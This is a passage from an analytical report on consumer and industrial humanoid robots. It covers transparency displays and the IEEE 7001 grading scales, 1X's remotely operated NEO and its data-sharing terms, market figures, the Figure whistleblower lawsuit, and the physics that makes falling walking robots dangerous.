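| Accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gains in accuracy are large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 online and p = 0.0013 in person). In the in-person test, Wortham and colleagues also counted a question about why the robot sometimes stopped, so the maximum score may have been 8 rather than the stated 6.

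Many viewers who saw the display still misunderstood the robot. People with science or technology degrees guessed that it was mapping the room in three dimensions, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. Online, the display highlighted the sleep drive each time R5 lay still with its lights off, yet only one viewer who saw it realised the robot was sleeping. In person, 89% of those with the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but on average they scored under 60% of the maximum. The display may have raised some people's confidence more than their understanding.

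Participants also didn't have to predict R5's next action, so the experiments are better evidence that a display helps people explain what a robot is doing than that it helps them anticipate what it will do next. The labels also gave viewers part of the answer, because "Detect Human" comes close to stating the robot's task. Showing such labels is a good use of a display, but it works only if the robot's decisions have names.

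R5's screen showed the drives that actually determined its actions. In a layered humanoid, a screen could show the reasoning model's intermediate goal if that goal is in English. If the goal is a list of numbers, another program has to translate it, and the translation can be wrong.

A display of priorities also comes closer than the other methods to showing the values a robot acts on. R5 ranked protecting its motors above detecting a human, which people might want to know about a machine sent to search a collapsed building. But a list of priorities is informative only when it is short and fixed, and a robot controlled by a language model may have no such list.

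A household is unlikely to put a monitor beside its robot. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham later built a version for phones that uses augmented reality to show the robot's goals and priorities in real time. It could help an owner find out why the robot keeps stopping, but a visitor would first have to know that the app exists.

### IEEE 7001: transparency in grades

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including care robots and medical software (IEEE, 2022). The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the groups the standard serves: users, the wider public, people who certify systems, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases. Each group has its own scale because each needs different information.

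Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, whose scales run from 0 for no transparency to 5. In abbreviated form, two of its scales for robots are:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A timed log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
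| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A robot has to meet every lower level to earn a higher one on the investigators' scale, but not on the users' scale. An imaginary home humanoid might receive these grades:

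| Group | What the maker provides | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual, and spoken explanations of the last action | 1 and 3 |
| Public | The robot announces that it is a robot, but gives visitors no information about what it records | 1 |
| Certifiers | Safety certification, a description of the system and an account of how the maker validated it | 2 |
| Investigators | A full log with decisions and reasons, in the company's own format | 2 |
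| Legal experts | Certified quality management, but no ethical risk assessment | 1 |

The imaginary humanoid reaches only level 2 for investigators, even though it records nearly everything they could want. Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing open or industry standard, and in 2021 there was none for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes one, partly so that designers can share and adapt recorders across different robots. If the maker adopted such a format, the humanoid could rise to level 4 without recording anything new.

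A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a humanoid with only a good manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading, and that makers should give the grade for every group. They would use an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a product needs. In their example, a hospital cleaning robot does not need levels 3 and 4 for users because lights and sounds can indicate its few behaviours.

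The maker of a general-purpose humanoid cannot list everything the robot might do, so the manual will be incomplete and the robot's ability to answer questions matters more. "What would you do if I fell down?" is a good question to ask a care robot in advance.

The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, but a language model can give a plausible reason or cite a rule that had no influence on what the robot did. An assessor can easily confirm that a robot answers "what if" questions, but would need an experiment to check whether the answers are accurate. For example, the assessor could ask the robot what it would do if a person fell, stage a fall with a dummy, and compare the robot's behaviour with its answer.

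Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors, and they cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. They also doubt whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does. They think grading such systems is still worthwhile, because a low grade reveals the lack of transparency. That is reasonable, as long as the grade reflects the quality of the explanations as well as their existence.

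The two scales mostly cover what people can learn before the robot acts or after it has finished, but the visitor at the counter has no time to ask it anything once its hand is moving.

### Posture, gaze and approach

Liu and colleagues think a humanoid needs "legible posture, gaze, and approach behavior". It should use gaze and posture to show what it intends before it acts, so that people don't have to watch it constantly.

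The recommended design for gaze has a camera at about human eye level, 1.5 to 1.7 metres from the floor, and a neck that can turn in at least two directions. The robot can then glance at something without turning its whole torso, a movement people might find aggressive. When it hands over an object, it can show that it is uncertain by moving more slowly and leaving more space. If someone is still busy with one plate, it can relieve the pressure on them by holding back the next.

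As risk increases, Liu and colleagues want the robot to become slower, less stiff and less autonomous, and to signal more strongly through gaze, exaggerated movement and clear sounds or lights. Slowing down is sensible, but exaggerated movement should stay within the limit that Dragan and Srinivasa found, especially near people, because a hand that swings wide to show that it isn't going for the knife might swing towards a child.

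A robot's gaze can also mislead people. People could tell what Cog was processing from the direction of its eyes. But a current humanoid may have wide-angle cameras in its head and others in its hands, so it can act on things its head isn't facing. Designers then have to add head turns as a signal, which is accurate only if they link it to the robot's next action. A visitor who sees the head pointing towards her can't be sure that the robot has detected her.

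Liu and colleagues offer design recommendations more than findings. They sort robots' means of expression into classes, ranging from lights and sounds to faces on screens, moving mechanical heads and synthetic skin. They say richer expression can speed up trust and coordination, but the effect depends on the task, the culture and what people expect. They ask designers to test such claims in controlled studies that measure time and errors as well as trust.

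### Does a human shape make intentions easier to read?

A human shape helps onlookers read a robot's intentions. According to Liu and colleagues, people intuitively understand and predict movements that resemble their own, and visitors to the robot Kismet could direct its gaze within seconds. A humanoid that leans forward and extends an arm uses signals that people learned in childhood.

People start reading such signals in infancy. Wortham and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Kamewari and colleagues of babies six and a half months old. The researchers measured how long the babies looked at different events to infer whether they took a movement to have a goal. The babies attributed goals to a person and to a humanoid robot, but not to a moving box.

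This is good evidence that a human-like appearance encourages people to look for a goal before culture has had much chance to teach them to, but it doesn't show that they find the right one. If a fault makes a humanoid's arm jerk, the same tendency could lead an onlooker to think the movement was deliberate.

Adults make this error even with a plain machine. R5 had tracks and hardly looked human, yet viewers thought it was planning to map the room or throw things. Online, those who saw its decisions on a screen were more likely to say it was thinking. This surprised Wortham and colleagues, who had expected people to describe the robot in less human terms if they could see how it worked. The effect was much weaker in person, where it could have been due to chance.

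In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its decisions aloud as it made them, for situations where a screen is impractical. In initial experiments, this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had. Speech is the more human-like cue, but it had no obvious advantage over the display, which suggests that people benefited mainly from the information about the robot's decisions. Kismet's random syllables were also human-like, but they carried no information about what the robot would do next.

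None of these experiments directly tests whether people can predict a humanoid's actions more easily than those of another robot with the same abilities. Researchers could film a humanoid and a wheeled machine with plain arms doing the same tasks, stop each film early and ask viewers what happens next and how sure they are. If viewers of the humanoid were more confident but no more accurate, the human shape would have made things worse by giving them unwarranted confidence.

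On present evidence, a human shape probably helps people recognise a robot's simple goals, such as which object it is about to take, when its head and arms move as a person's would. But the shape is a poor guide to what the robot can do, and it doesn't show whether a remote operator or the robot's own software is in control. Either could turn the robot's head towards a knife in the same way, so a visitor needs a light or a spoken announcement to know which one is in control.

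## 1X's NEO: selling AI to households in a human-shaped body

The American company 1X opened pre-orders for its home robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025, calling it the first humanoid ready for consumers. Light rings in place of its ears change colour while a company employee controls it remotely. NEO is a direct test of the claim that humanoids are a good way to bring AI to the public, because 1X wants ordinary households to pay for the robot and help train it.

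### What the buyer pays for

NEO is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). 1X's order page, *NEO*, lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a carrying capacity of 55 pounds and a battery life of four hours. Tendons pull its limbs, and it has a soft body in a knitted suit, partly so that it does less harm if it bumps into someone.

Customers can buy NEO for $20,000 with priority delivery, or rent it later for $499 a month. Renters must commit to at least six months, according to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). The total rent would equal the purchase price after about 40 months. Customers can reserve a robot with a refundable $200 deposit.

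At the launch, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised that from the first day NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. It also described the robot folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying rooms. A built-in language model would hold conversations, keep shopping lists and suggest meals from the ingredients on the counter.

On its order page, 1X promises early owners only "basic autonomy" and gives laundry as an example of a job for a remote operator. Dar Sleeper, the head of product and design, was interviewed in Koetsier's *Neo humanoid robot* a week or two after 1X announced its new factory in April 2026. He put laundry from start to finish on "full-self-driving-level timelines", comparing it to driverless cars, which have taken far longer than their makers promised. He expects NEO to be useful first for small things, such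 as putting away a sweatshirt left on the couch. That is not much for $20,000, but it is realistic, since Figure's robots cleared a floor of toys only 40% of the time.

NEO also can't cook yet or work outdoors, and its hands are waterproof but its body isn't, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*.

### One unfamiliar chore

When NEO doesn't know how to do something, the owner can book a session of Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee controls the robot. The company's example, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, is preparing for dinner guests. The owner might book a session for this if NEO had never laid a table.

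The owner picks a time in the app. At that time, she gives the operator access with a spoken command or on her phone, and the rings on NEO's ears change colour. The operator, who works in the United States, puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees the dining room through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about adult eye level. He guides the robot's arms to the cutlery drawer and back. If the robot drops a fork, he can use its arms to pick it up and try again.

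The session also produces a recording that pairs the camera images with the robot's movements. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, 1X uses such demonstrations to fine-tune its AI models. Owners then receive the improved model in a software update. Unlike the films in Figure's Index, the recording doesn't have to be converted from a human body to a robot's, because NEO itself made the movements. But laying one table gives the model only one example, and it would probably need many more before it could lay a different table in another house.

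This is why 1X wants so many robots in homes. If 10,000 NEOs each had one hour of Expert Mode a week, the company would collect 10,000 hours of recordings a week and match the *HumanScale* estimate of all public robot data in two weeks. It would also need 250 operators working 40 hours a week with no gaps between appointments. If an operator cost $30 an hour, weekly sessions would use up about $130 of a customer's $499 monthly rent, and daily sessions would cost about $900 a month. At that price 1X could not afford to run the robots by remote control for long, so it has a strong reason to automate the work or ration the sessions.

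In January 2026 the company introduced the 1X World Model, which is meant to reduce the need for operators. Given an instruction, the model generates a short video of how the task should look, then turns the video into movements. SMARTmania reports that it needs 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement. It still had trouble with pouring and drawing.

### The bargain over household data

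Bernt Børnich, the founder and chief executive of 1X, describes the arrangement as a social contract. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) quotes his reason: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Sleeper adds that homes supply far more varied data than factories, and that homeowners forgive more mistakes. He says that if NEO drops a beer once in every 50 or 100 trips to the fridge, he will ask it for another, whereas factories need 99.9% accuracy.

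He is probably right on both points, but other companies offer households better terms. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, sends a cleaner covered in sensors to customers' homes, according to Hindustan Times. The first three hours are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, apparently because a second recording of the same home is worth less than the first. Figure pays people for their videos. NEO's early buyers would pay $20,000 and also supply data to train a model that 1X would own and use for every later customer.

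The contract is also looser than Børnich made it sound, since 1X says NEO works without data sharing and owners can opt out at any time. An owner who opts out could presumably still receive updates developed with other people's data. Opting out is good for privacy, but if most owners did it, the robot would improve slowly.

For people who do take part, 1X offers several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
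|---|---|---|
| The owner books each session and lets the operator in | Unannounced visits | Guests and children, who may not have agreed |
| The ear rings change colour | An operator working unnoticed | People in another room, who can't see the rings |
| 1X can blur people in the image | The operator seeing who is there | Letters, medicines, the layout of the home |
| The owner marks no-go areas | The robot entering a bedroom or bathroom | Whatever the cameras can see through an open door |
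| The owner opts out of training | Further use of the data to improve NEO | Data that has already shaped a model |

The no-go areas also limit what NEO can do, since, as SMARTmania points out, a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. The lights show that an operator is connected, but NEO may also send some sensor data to 1X's servers when it works alone. 1X says it does not store that data there.

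Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer and former official in the New York Attorney General's office, describes the problem in the table's last row. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), she says that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". She also warns that a subpoena, a search warrant or an intruder could expose data that owners believe is private. 1X's *Privacy Policy* lets 1X give customers' information to the authorities where the law requires it, and transfer it to a buyer if the company is sold. A prospective owner may want to ask whether this information includes video from the robot.

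A promise not to misuse recordings protects people only if everyone who handles the recordings keeps it. In 2020, development versions of the Roomba robot vacuum photographed the homes of testers, who had consented. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the images, and some of them shared images in private social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The vacuum's maker, iRobot, and the labelling company both said that this broke their agreements. 1X uses its own employees, which should reduce this risk, but someone who broke into NEO's controls could move it around the house and open drawers as well as watch.

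TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 47% were unsure but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper, 39% called it awful and a breach of privacy, and 6% were happy to let NEO train there. People who answer such polls don't represent the general public, but one might have expected more enthusiasm from followers of a technology site.

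### Two tests with a stopwatch

Before the launch, Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO while an operator in a headset controlled everything it did. The robot took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put a few glasses and dishes into the dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). Folding a shirt took two minutes. NEO nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher and twisted its arm trying to dance the Macarena.

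As with Sanctuary AI's pilots, these times show the limits of the equipment, not of the AI. A better AI model might not make NEO faster, especially if it learned from slow demonstrations. But this was one test of an early machine, and 1X has since redesigned the hands. Koetsier saw the new ones in a private video and called them "literally AMAZING", but gave no timings.

Daring Fireball, a technology blog, called the product a scam and predicted that it would never reach practical autonomy. "Scam" is too strong, because 1X told Stern and its customers about the operators. The prediction may be wrong, but 1X would need an independent test of NEO working alone to refute it.

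The Straits Times article *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home* describes a reporter's trial of a robot that worked mostly on its own. A company in Shenzhen charged 149 yuan to send the robot, a wheeled model called Quanta X1 Pro, for three hours with an engineer and a housekeeper, Aunty Tan. The robot straightened chairs, put shoes on a rack and folded four pieces of laundry, including a pair of trousers and a cardigan that took nearly nine minutes each. It wiped the table but left crumbs, and it failed to pull a full bag out of the bin. In the same time, Aunty Tan washed the dishes, scrubbed the toilet, mopped the floor and cleaned the rest of the flat.

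Quanta also got stuck on the flat's raised threshold and the engineer had to help it in, which is a small point in favour of NEO's legs. But most of Quanta's trouble was with its hands, and legs would not have helped with the cardigan or the bin bag.

### Ten thousand deposits

1X says that customers reserved its first year's production of 10,000 robots in five days. At $200 each, the deposits would total $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer bought a robot outright. Customers can still back out before paying the rest, so the reservations are better evidence of curiosity than of demand.

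In 1X's *NEO Factory* (April 2026), Børnich said the question customers asked most was "Where is my NEO?" He answered that some would get theirs that year and others later. The company had started full-scale production in Hayward, California, but was giving priority to its own staff, who would test the robots at home. By then the factory had made 17,000 motors. NEO has 75 powered joints, so that would be enough for a few hundred robots, depending on how many joints use that type of motor.

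Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed no confirmed delivery to a customer when it updated its guide on 30 November, which left 1X a month to keep its promise. A short delay would not discredit the product. Sleeper, who worked on Tesla's Cybertruck, recalls that its buyers waited four years after pre-ordering, even though people already knew how to make cars. He also says nobody wants to do a robot's laundry, so his team is redesigning NEO's suit each week in the hope that the robot will be able to take it off and wash it.

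Nobody outside 1X can yet say how well NEO works for paying households, whether they keep using it, or how often the robot needs an operator.

### Who is buying humanoids

Chinese companies, meanwhile, are shipping humanoids in large numbers. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that makers shipped 16,500 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. About 97% came from Chinese companies, including about 4,900 from AgiBot, 4,500 from UBTech and 4,400 from Unitree. Companies from other countries shipped roughly 500.

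Few of these robots do chores. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that the number actually working is only in the low thousands. Shipment figures are therefore a poor measure of how much AI is reaching the public through robots, because a laboratory may buy a humanoid to find out what it can do.

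Prices have fallen quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids dropped by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) to 166,400. An average also falls when a company starts to sell smaller or simpler models, so the price of any one robot may have fallen less. The list prices in late 2026 cover a wide range:

| Robot | Maker | Price | How it is sold |
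|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Air | Unitree | $4,900 | Online |
| G1 | Unitree | $13,500 | Online |
| NEO | 1X | $20,000 | Pre-order, United States |
| H2 | Unitree | $29,900 | Online |
| Digit | Agility Robotics | About $200,000 | To businesses only |

NEO costs more than some other humanoids a person can order. The extra money buys household skills and access to people who can step in when those skills aren't enough. If general models such as Astra learn to control any humanoid in a kitchen, a cheaper robot could become a serious rival to NEO.

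### Robots at work in factories

Most of 1X's American competitors have started in factories and warehouses, where the work is repetitive. Figure says that its Figure 02 helped to produce 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025, and that the newer Figure 03 now picks parts for assembly. The total doesn't show how much of the work the robot did on each car, and would be the same if it had handled only one part.

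Agility's Digit has the longest record. The company reports more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, or about 32 years of full-time work for one person. At a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO, Digit has moved over 100,000 plastic boxes with about 98% accuracy. If the other 2% went wrong, Digit would have mishandled about 2,000 boxes, compared with about 100 at the 99.9% accuracy that Sleeper says factories demand.

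Agility listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so its accounts are public. Nexithon Technologies found revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales for the first half of the year, and three robots at Agility's flagship customer. In *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*, da Costa reports that Agility lost $138.1 million in 2025 on revenue of about $1.78 million, about 64% of which came from related parties. Orders for the next model exceed $300 million, but they depend on Agility meeting conditions. Agility's robot, Digit, evidently does real work, but it is much less certain that companies will pay enough for that work to support a business.

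Tesla has not set a price for its humanoid, Optimus, and aims to deliver the first ones to outside customers around the end of 2027.

Factories have their own version of Expert Mode. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says that its wheeled humanoid, AIR, starts every job under an operator's control and typically learns to do it alone within a month. The robot is still in testing, but the company's claim is plausible for a single repeated task. Household tasks change from day to day, which makes homes a good source of data but also means that NEO's operators may have to keep teaching it new jobs long after a factory robot has learned its one.

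### The people behind the robot

Gizmodo objects that NEO's owner pays $20,000 to invite a stranger into the home to "sort of do your chores". On this view, the robot mainly hides a worker, so the machine seems clever and the person doing the work gets no credit.

1X can answer that it hides nothing, since it advertises Expert Mode as a feature and the lights show when an operator is present. Tesla was less open at an event in October 2024, where its Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. People controlled part of what the robots did, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention this on stage.

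Being open about remote operation avoids deceiving customers, but it doesn't resolve the problem of labour. If a worker in a headset needs five minutes to load a few dishes, he is far less productive than he would be in the kitchen. The arrangement makes economic sense only if the recording is valuable, the owner will pay extra not to have a person in the house, or the worker's wages are low. Some delivery-robot companies already use staff in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets. 1X employs its operators in the United States, but competition could push it to hire in low-wage countries too.

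1X's better reply is that the labour is temporary. Nobody can check this yet, but it would be easy to check once customers have robots if 1X published the minutes of operator time for each hour that NEO works. A fall from 40 minutes to two over a few years would support the company's claim that the operators are teaching NEO, while a figure that stayed at 40 would support Gizmodo's view.

The other objection is that robots will take jobs. Sleeper answers that NEO can help where there are labour shortages or ageing populations. Embodied AI makes a similar argument, citing Deloitte projections that up to 1.9 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2033 and that people will still account for more than 80% of factory task hours. But a company that sells robots is citing these figures, and 1.9 million is the worst case. A shortage of factory workers is also weak evidence about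 the prospects of house cleaners. Some jobs go unfilled because the pay is too low, so a robot could hold wages down even without replacing anyone.

The objection is about future job losses, because a few thousand working humanoids can't have displaced many people, and in Shenzhen Aunty Tan's job looked safe. Much of what NEO would do is housework that owners already do themselves, unpaid. Remote operation is a more immediate threat to paid cleaners. If the robots become faster to control, operators in a country with lower wages could take over the cleaners' work before robots learn to do it alone.

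### The phone in the owner's pocket

Humanoids start far behind phones and computers, which already reach well over a billion people. A company can give those people an improved language model within days, without them needing a new machine. 1X hopes to be making 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. At that rate, building a billion would take 10,000 years, though production would certainly grow in that time.

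Much of what 1X calls NEO's "personalized intelligence" would work as well on a phone. Jang and colleagues list reminders, appointments, shopping lists and language lessons. They present not needing "devices with screens" as an advantage, but a smart speaker offers that too. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body, which could sit on a mantelpiece and control the home.

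NEO's body is worth its price only if it does physical work. A man with a bad back can get advice on lifting from AI on his phone, but NEO might carry a heavy basket up the stairs for him. For someone who would otherwise have to pay a carer or move out, $499 a month could be cheap. But those customers would also suffer most if the robot fell or needed an appointment with an operator. Everyone else can compare NEO with cheaper machines and human help. A robot vacuum cleans the floor for a fraction of the price. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics brings a humanoid to customers' homes for $60 an hour, so a month's rent for NEO would pay for about eight hours of that service.

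Sleeper compares NEO with the early personal computer, which spread through consumers while business contracts were still delayed by bureaucracy. The comparison supports selling to enthusiasts first, since they will tolerate faults and report them. But an early computer could run a spreadsheet on the day it arrived, while NEO may need a 1X employee to operate it remotely.

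## The Figure safety lawsuit and the dangers of walking machines near people

A household robot has to work within arm's reach of its owners. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, says the company's robots were too dangerous for that. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he sued Figure in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Figure denies this. Many of the dangers he describes come from strong, fast arms, which a robot on wheels can also have, but legs add the danger of a fall.

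### What Gruendel alleges

Gruendel had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety when he joined Figure in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his complaint, in which he says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for the robots. Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety plan but allegedly told him that they disliked written product requirements. Testers can check a robot against a written requirement, such as a maximum force for an arm.

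In early 2025, Adcock allegedly asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says he wrote a plan, but that Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. Gruendel also prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports his claims that Figure "gutted" this second plan in the same month it closed a large funding round, and that this could have misled the investors.

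His main allegations about physical danger concern the Figure 02 robot. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists several of them:

| Allegation | What it would show, if true | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| In a test, the robot hit with 20 times the force that causes pain and more than twice the force that fractures an adult skull | The robot was strong enough to kill | How often it moves that fast in normal use |
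| A malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door | The robot's controls did not prevent a dangerous blow | What went wrong, and whether Figure fixed it |
| A robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head | People were standing too close | Why the leg moved |
| Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop, and removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance | Figure gave up some protection for reasons other than safety | Whether it added other safeguards |

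Gruendel says that after the impact test in July 2025, he warned Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury and got no reply. He then told Edelberg that Figure needed to move staff away from the robots immediately.

Figure dismissed him on 2 September, five weeks after a favourable review and a raise of $10,000 a year. He says the company cited a change in business direction. A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance, and that his allegations were falsehoods the company would discredit in court.

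The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and the review, if genuine, counts against the second. But Gruendel is the source for the first, and a company can change its mind about an employee in five weeks. Figure may also point out that in June 2025 he publicly praised its "safety-forward approach" to product development. He was writing about the battery, though, and battery safety doesn't reduce the risk of the robot hitting someone.

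Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. The press doesn't appear to have reported any ruling or settlement, so his claims remain allegations.

A verdict might reveal little about the robots, because the case is mainly about why Figure dismissed the plaintiff. A jury could find that Figure punished him for complaining without deciding whether his force measurements were right. It could also accept that his work was poor even if the measurements were right. The impact data and the two versions of the safety plan would be more useful to a prospective owner than the verdict. The owner would also need to see new tests, because Figure has since replaced the 02 with a robot that has padded limbs.

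### Why switching it off can make things worse

Gruendel says he pushed for an emergency stop button, and that Figure cooperated at first but then more or less abandoned the effort. The button can cut power to a factory arm bolted to the floor while brakes hold its joints in place, but a standing humanoid collapses when it loses power.

Engineers could make the robot kneel or sit before its motors switch off, but that takes time and depends on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed. They could also make the robot freeze with the power on. It would stay upright, but if its controls were faulty, it could still hit someone. An emergency stop is still worth having, especially if an arm is out of control, but on a walking robot it fully protects people only if they are clear of where the robot could fall.

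A walking robot also has to keep correcting its balance. Brooks writes that most current humanoids use a version of a method based on the zero-moment point, the point on the floor where the upward push on the feet effectively acts. For a robot whose centre of mass stays at a constant height, its position is roughly

p = x − (h/g) · a

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, h is its height, a is its horizontal acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The robot can control its balance through its feet only while p lies within the area they cover.

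Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, directly over the middle of a foot 25 centimetres long. The point where the ground effectively pushes on the foot can move 12.5 centimetres forwards or backwards before it reaches the edge, which lets the robot accelerate its body by at most about 1.4 metres per second squared. If someone bumps into the robot hard enough to require a bigger correction, it has to quickly step or swing its limbs.

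People have the same problem, but their bodies are springy, and their tendons store energy in one step and release it in the next. Brooks says that today's humanoids are stiffer and use powerful motors to pump energy into the body when it becomes unstable. If the robot recovers, its legs shed the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, its legs may swing freely with that energy and hit anyone nearby.

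A reader of Brooks's essay suggested that the robot cut power to its motors as soon as it detects a fall. Brooks answered that this is too late, because the limbs are already moving fast and will keep moving, "like an axe falling on you". Cutting power sooner would reduce their speed, but the robot would then fall after some stumbles it could have recovered from.

A robot can be dangerous even when something is holding it up. In security-camera footage that spread online in May 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a small crane began to thrash its arms and legs and dragged the crane along while two men backed away. The footage is good evidence that such a machine can quickly become dangerous, but it doesn't show what caused the thrashing.

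### The energy of a fall

Even a robot that goes limp and falls without swinging its limbs can hurt someone. The energy gravity can release in the fall is

E = mgh

where m is the robot's mass and h is the height of its centre of mass. With the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, a 30-kilogram robot has about 265 joules to lose and a 60-kilogram robot about 530. Dropping a 10-kilogram weight from 2.7 metres releases the same energy as the lighter robot's fall, and from 5.4 metres the same as the heavier one's.

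These figures are slightly too high, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still perhaps 10 centimetres above it. A person in the way would also receive only part of the energy. But if the robot falls like a stiff, uniform pole 1.7 metres long, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour.

Size matters more than these two examples suggest, because they differ only in mass. If a designer makes every part of a robot twice as long, twice as wide and twice as deep, it becomes eight times as heavy, and its centre of mass is also twice as high. The energy of a fall therefore grows with the fourth power of the robot's size:

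| Size of robot | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.5 kg | 0.45 m | 33 joules |
| Three-quarters | 25 kg | 0.68 m | 167 joules |
| Full | 60 kg | 0.90 m | 530 joules |

Brooks uses a similar argument to explain why people who have stood happily beside a half-size humanoid shouldn't expect a full-size one to be as safe. He estimates that the full-size robot has eight times the energy, counting only the greater mass that its motors have to accelerate. The increase could be larger, he adds, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows more slowly than its mass. A larger robot may need proportionally thicker legs, which add more weight.

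He advises staying at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't derive the distance, but it is reasonable. A robot 1.7 metres tall with an arm stretched above its head can reach more than two metres from its feet when it falls, and it may stumble forwards first.

The advice is almost impossible to follow in a home. A three-metre radius covers about 28 square metres, more than many kitchens, and a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them. If Brooks is right, full-size walking robots are currently unsuitable for the household and care work that their makers most often cite as a reason to build them.

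Brooks has an interest here, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but that doesn't change the physics. He also says he was much too close to a Digit when it fell over a few years ago.

### Lighter, softer, slower or on wheels

Makers can reduce the danger in several ways, such as building a lighter robot. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, so it would release about half as much energy in a fall as a 60-kilogram robot of the same height. Its tendon drives may also help, because they let designers put heavy motors in the body and keep the limbs light.

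Padding helps in a different way, by spreading the blow over a longer distance while leaving the energy of the fall almost unchanged. The average force of an impact is its energy divided by the stopping distance. A 50-joule blow has an average force of 5,000 newtons if the stopping distance is one centimetre, but 1,000 newtons if padding extends that distance to five centimetres. Foam on a robot's arm has to be thick to make this much difference, and a thick arm is less useful in tight spaces such as a crowded cupboard.

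Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* describes the Figure 03 as having foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. The sensors could help the robot stop pressing on someone, but they can't remove the energy of an arm already moving fast.

Moving slowly is the most effective protection against a blow from a robot's arm, because the arm's energy grows with the square of its speed. A three-kilogram forearm and hand carries 37.5 joules at five metres per second, but only 1.5 joules at one metre per second. Liu and colleagues' advice to slow down as risk increases is therefore right for ordinary work. But a robot has to move its legs quickly to catch itself when it trips, so designers must let it exceed the speed limit when it is most dangerous.

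A wheeled robot avoids that conflict if its base is wide and heavy enough to keep it upright without power. Brooks calls wheeled robots inherently safer for this reason, but he says even they have great difficulty getting safety approval. Some wheeled robots balance on two wheels, though, and fall over as walking robots do. A stable base also wouldn't have prevented the alleged punch to the refrigerator. A humanoid with a stable wheeled base and slow, padded arms addresses both dangers, but it can't handle stairs or thresholds.

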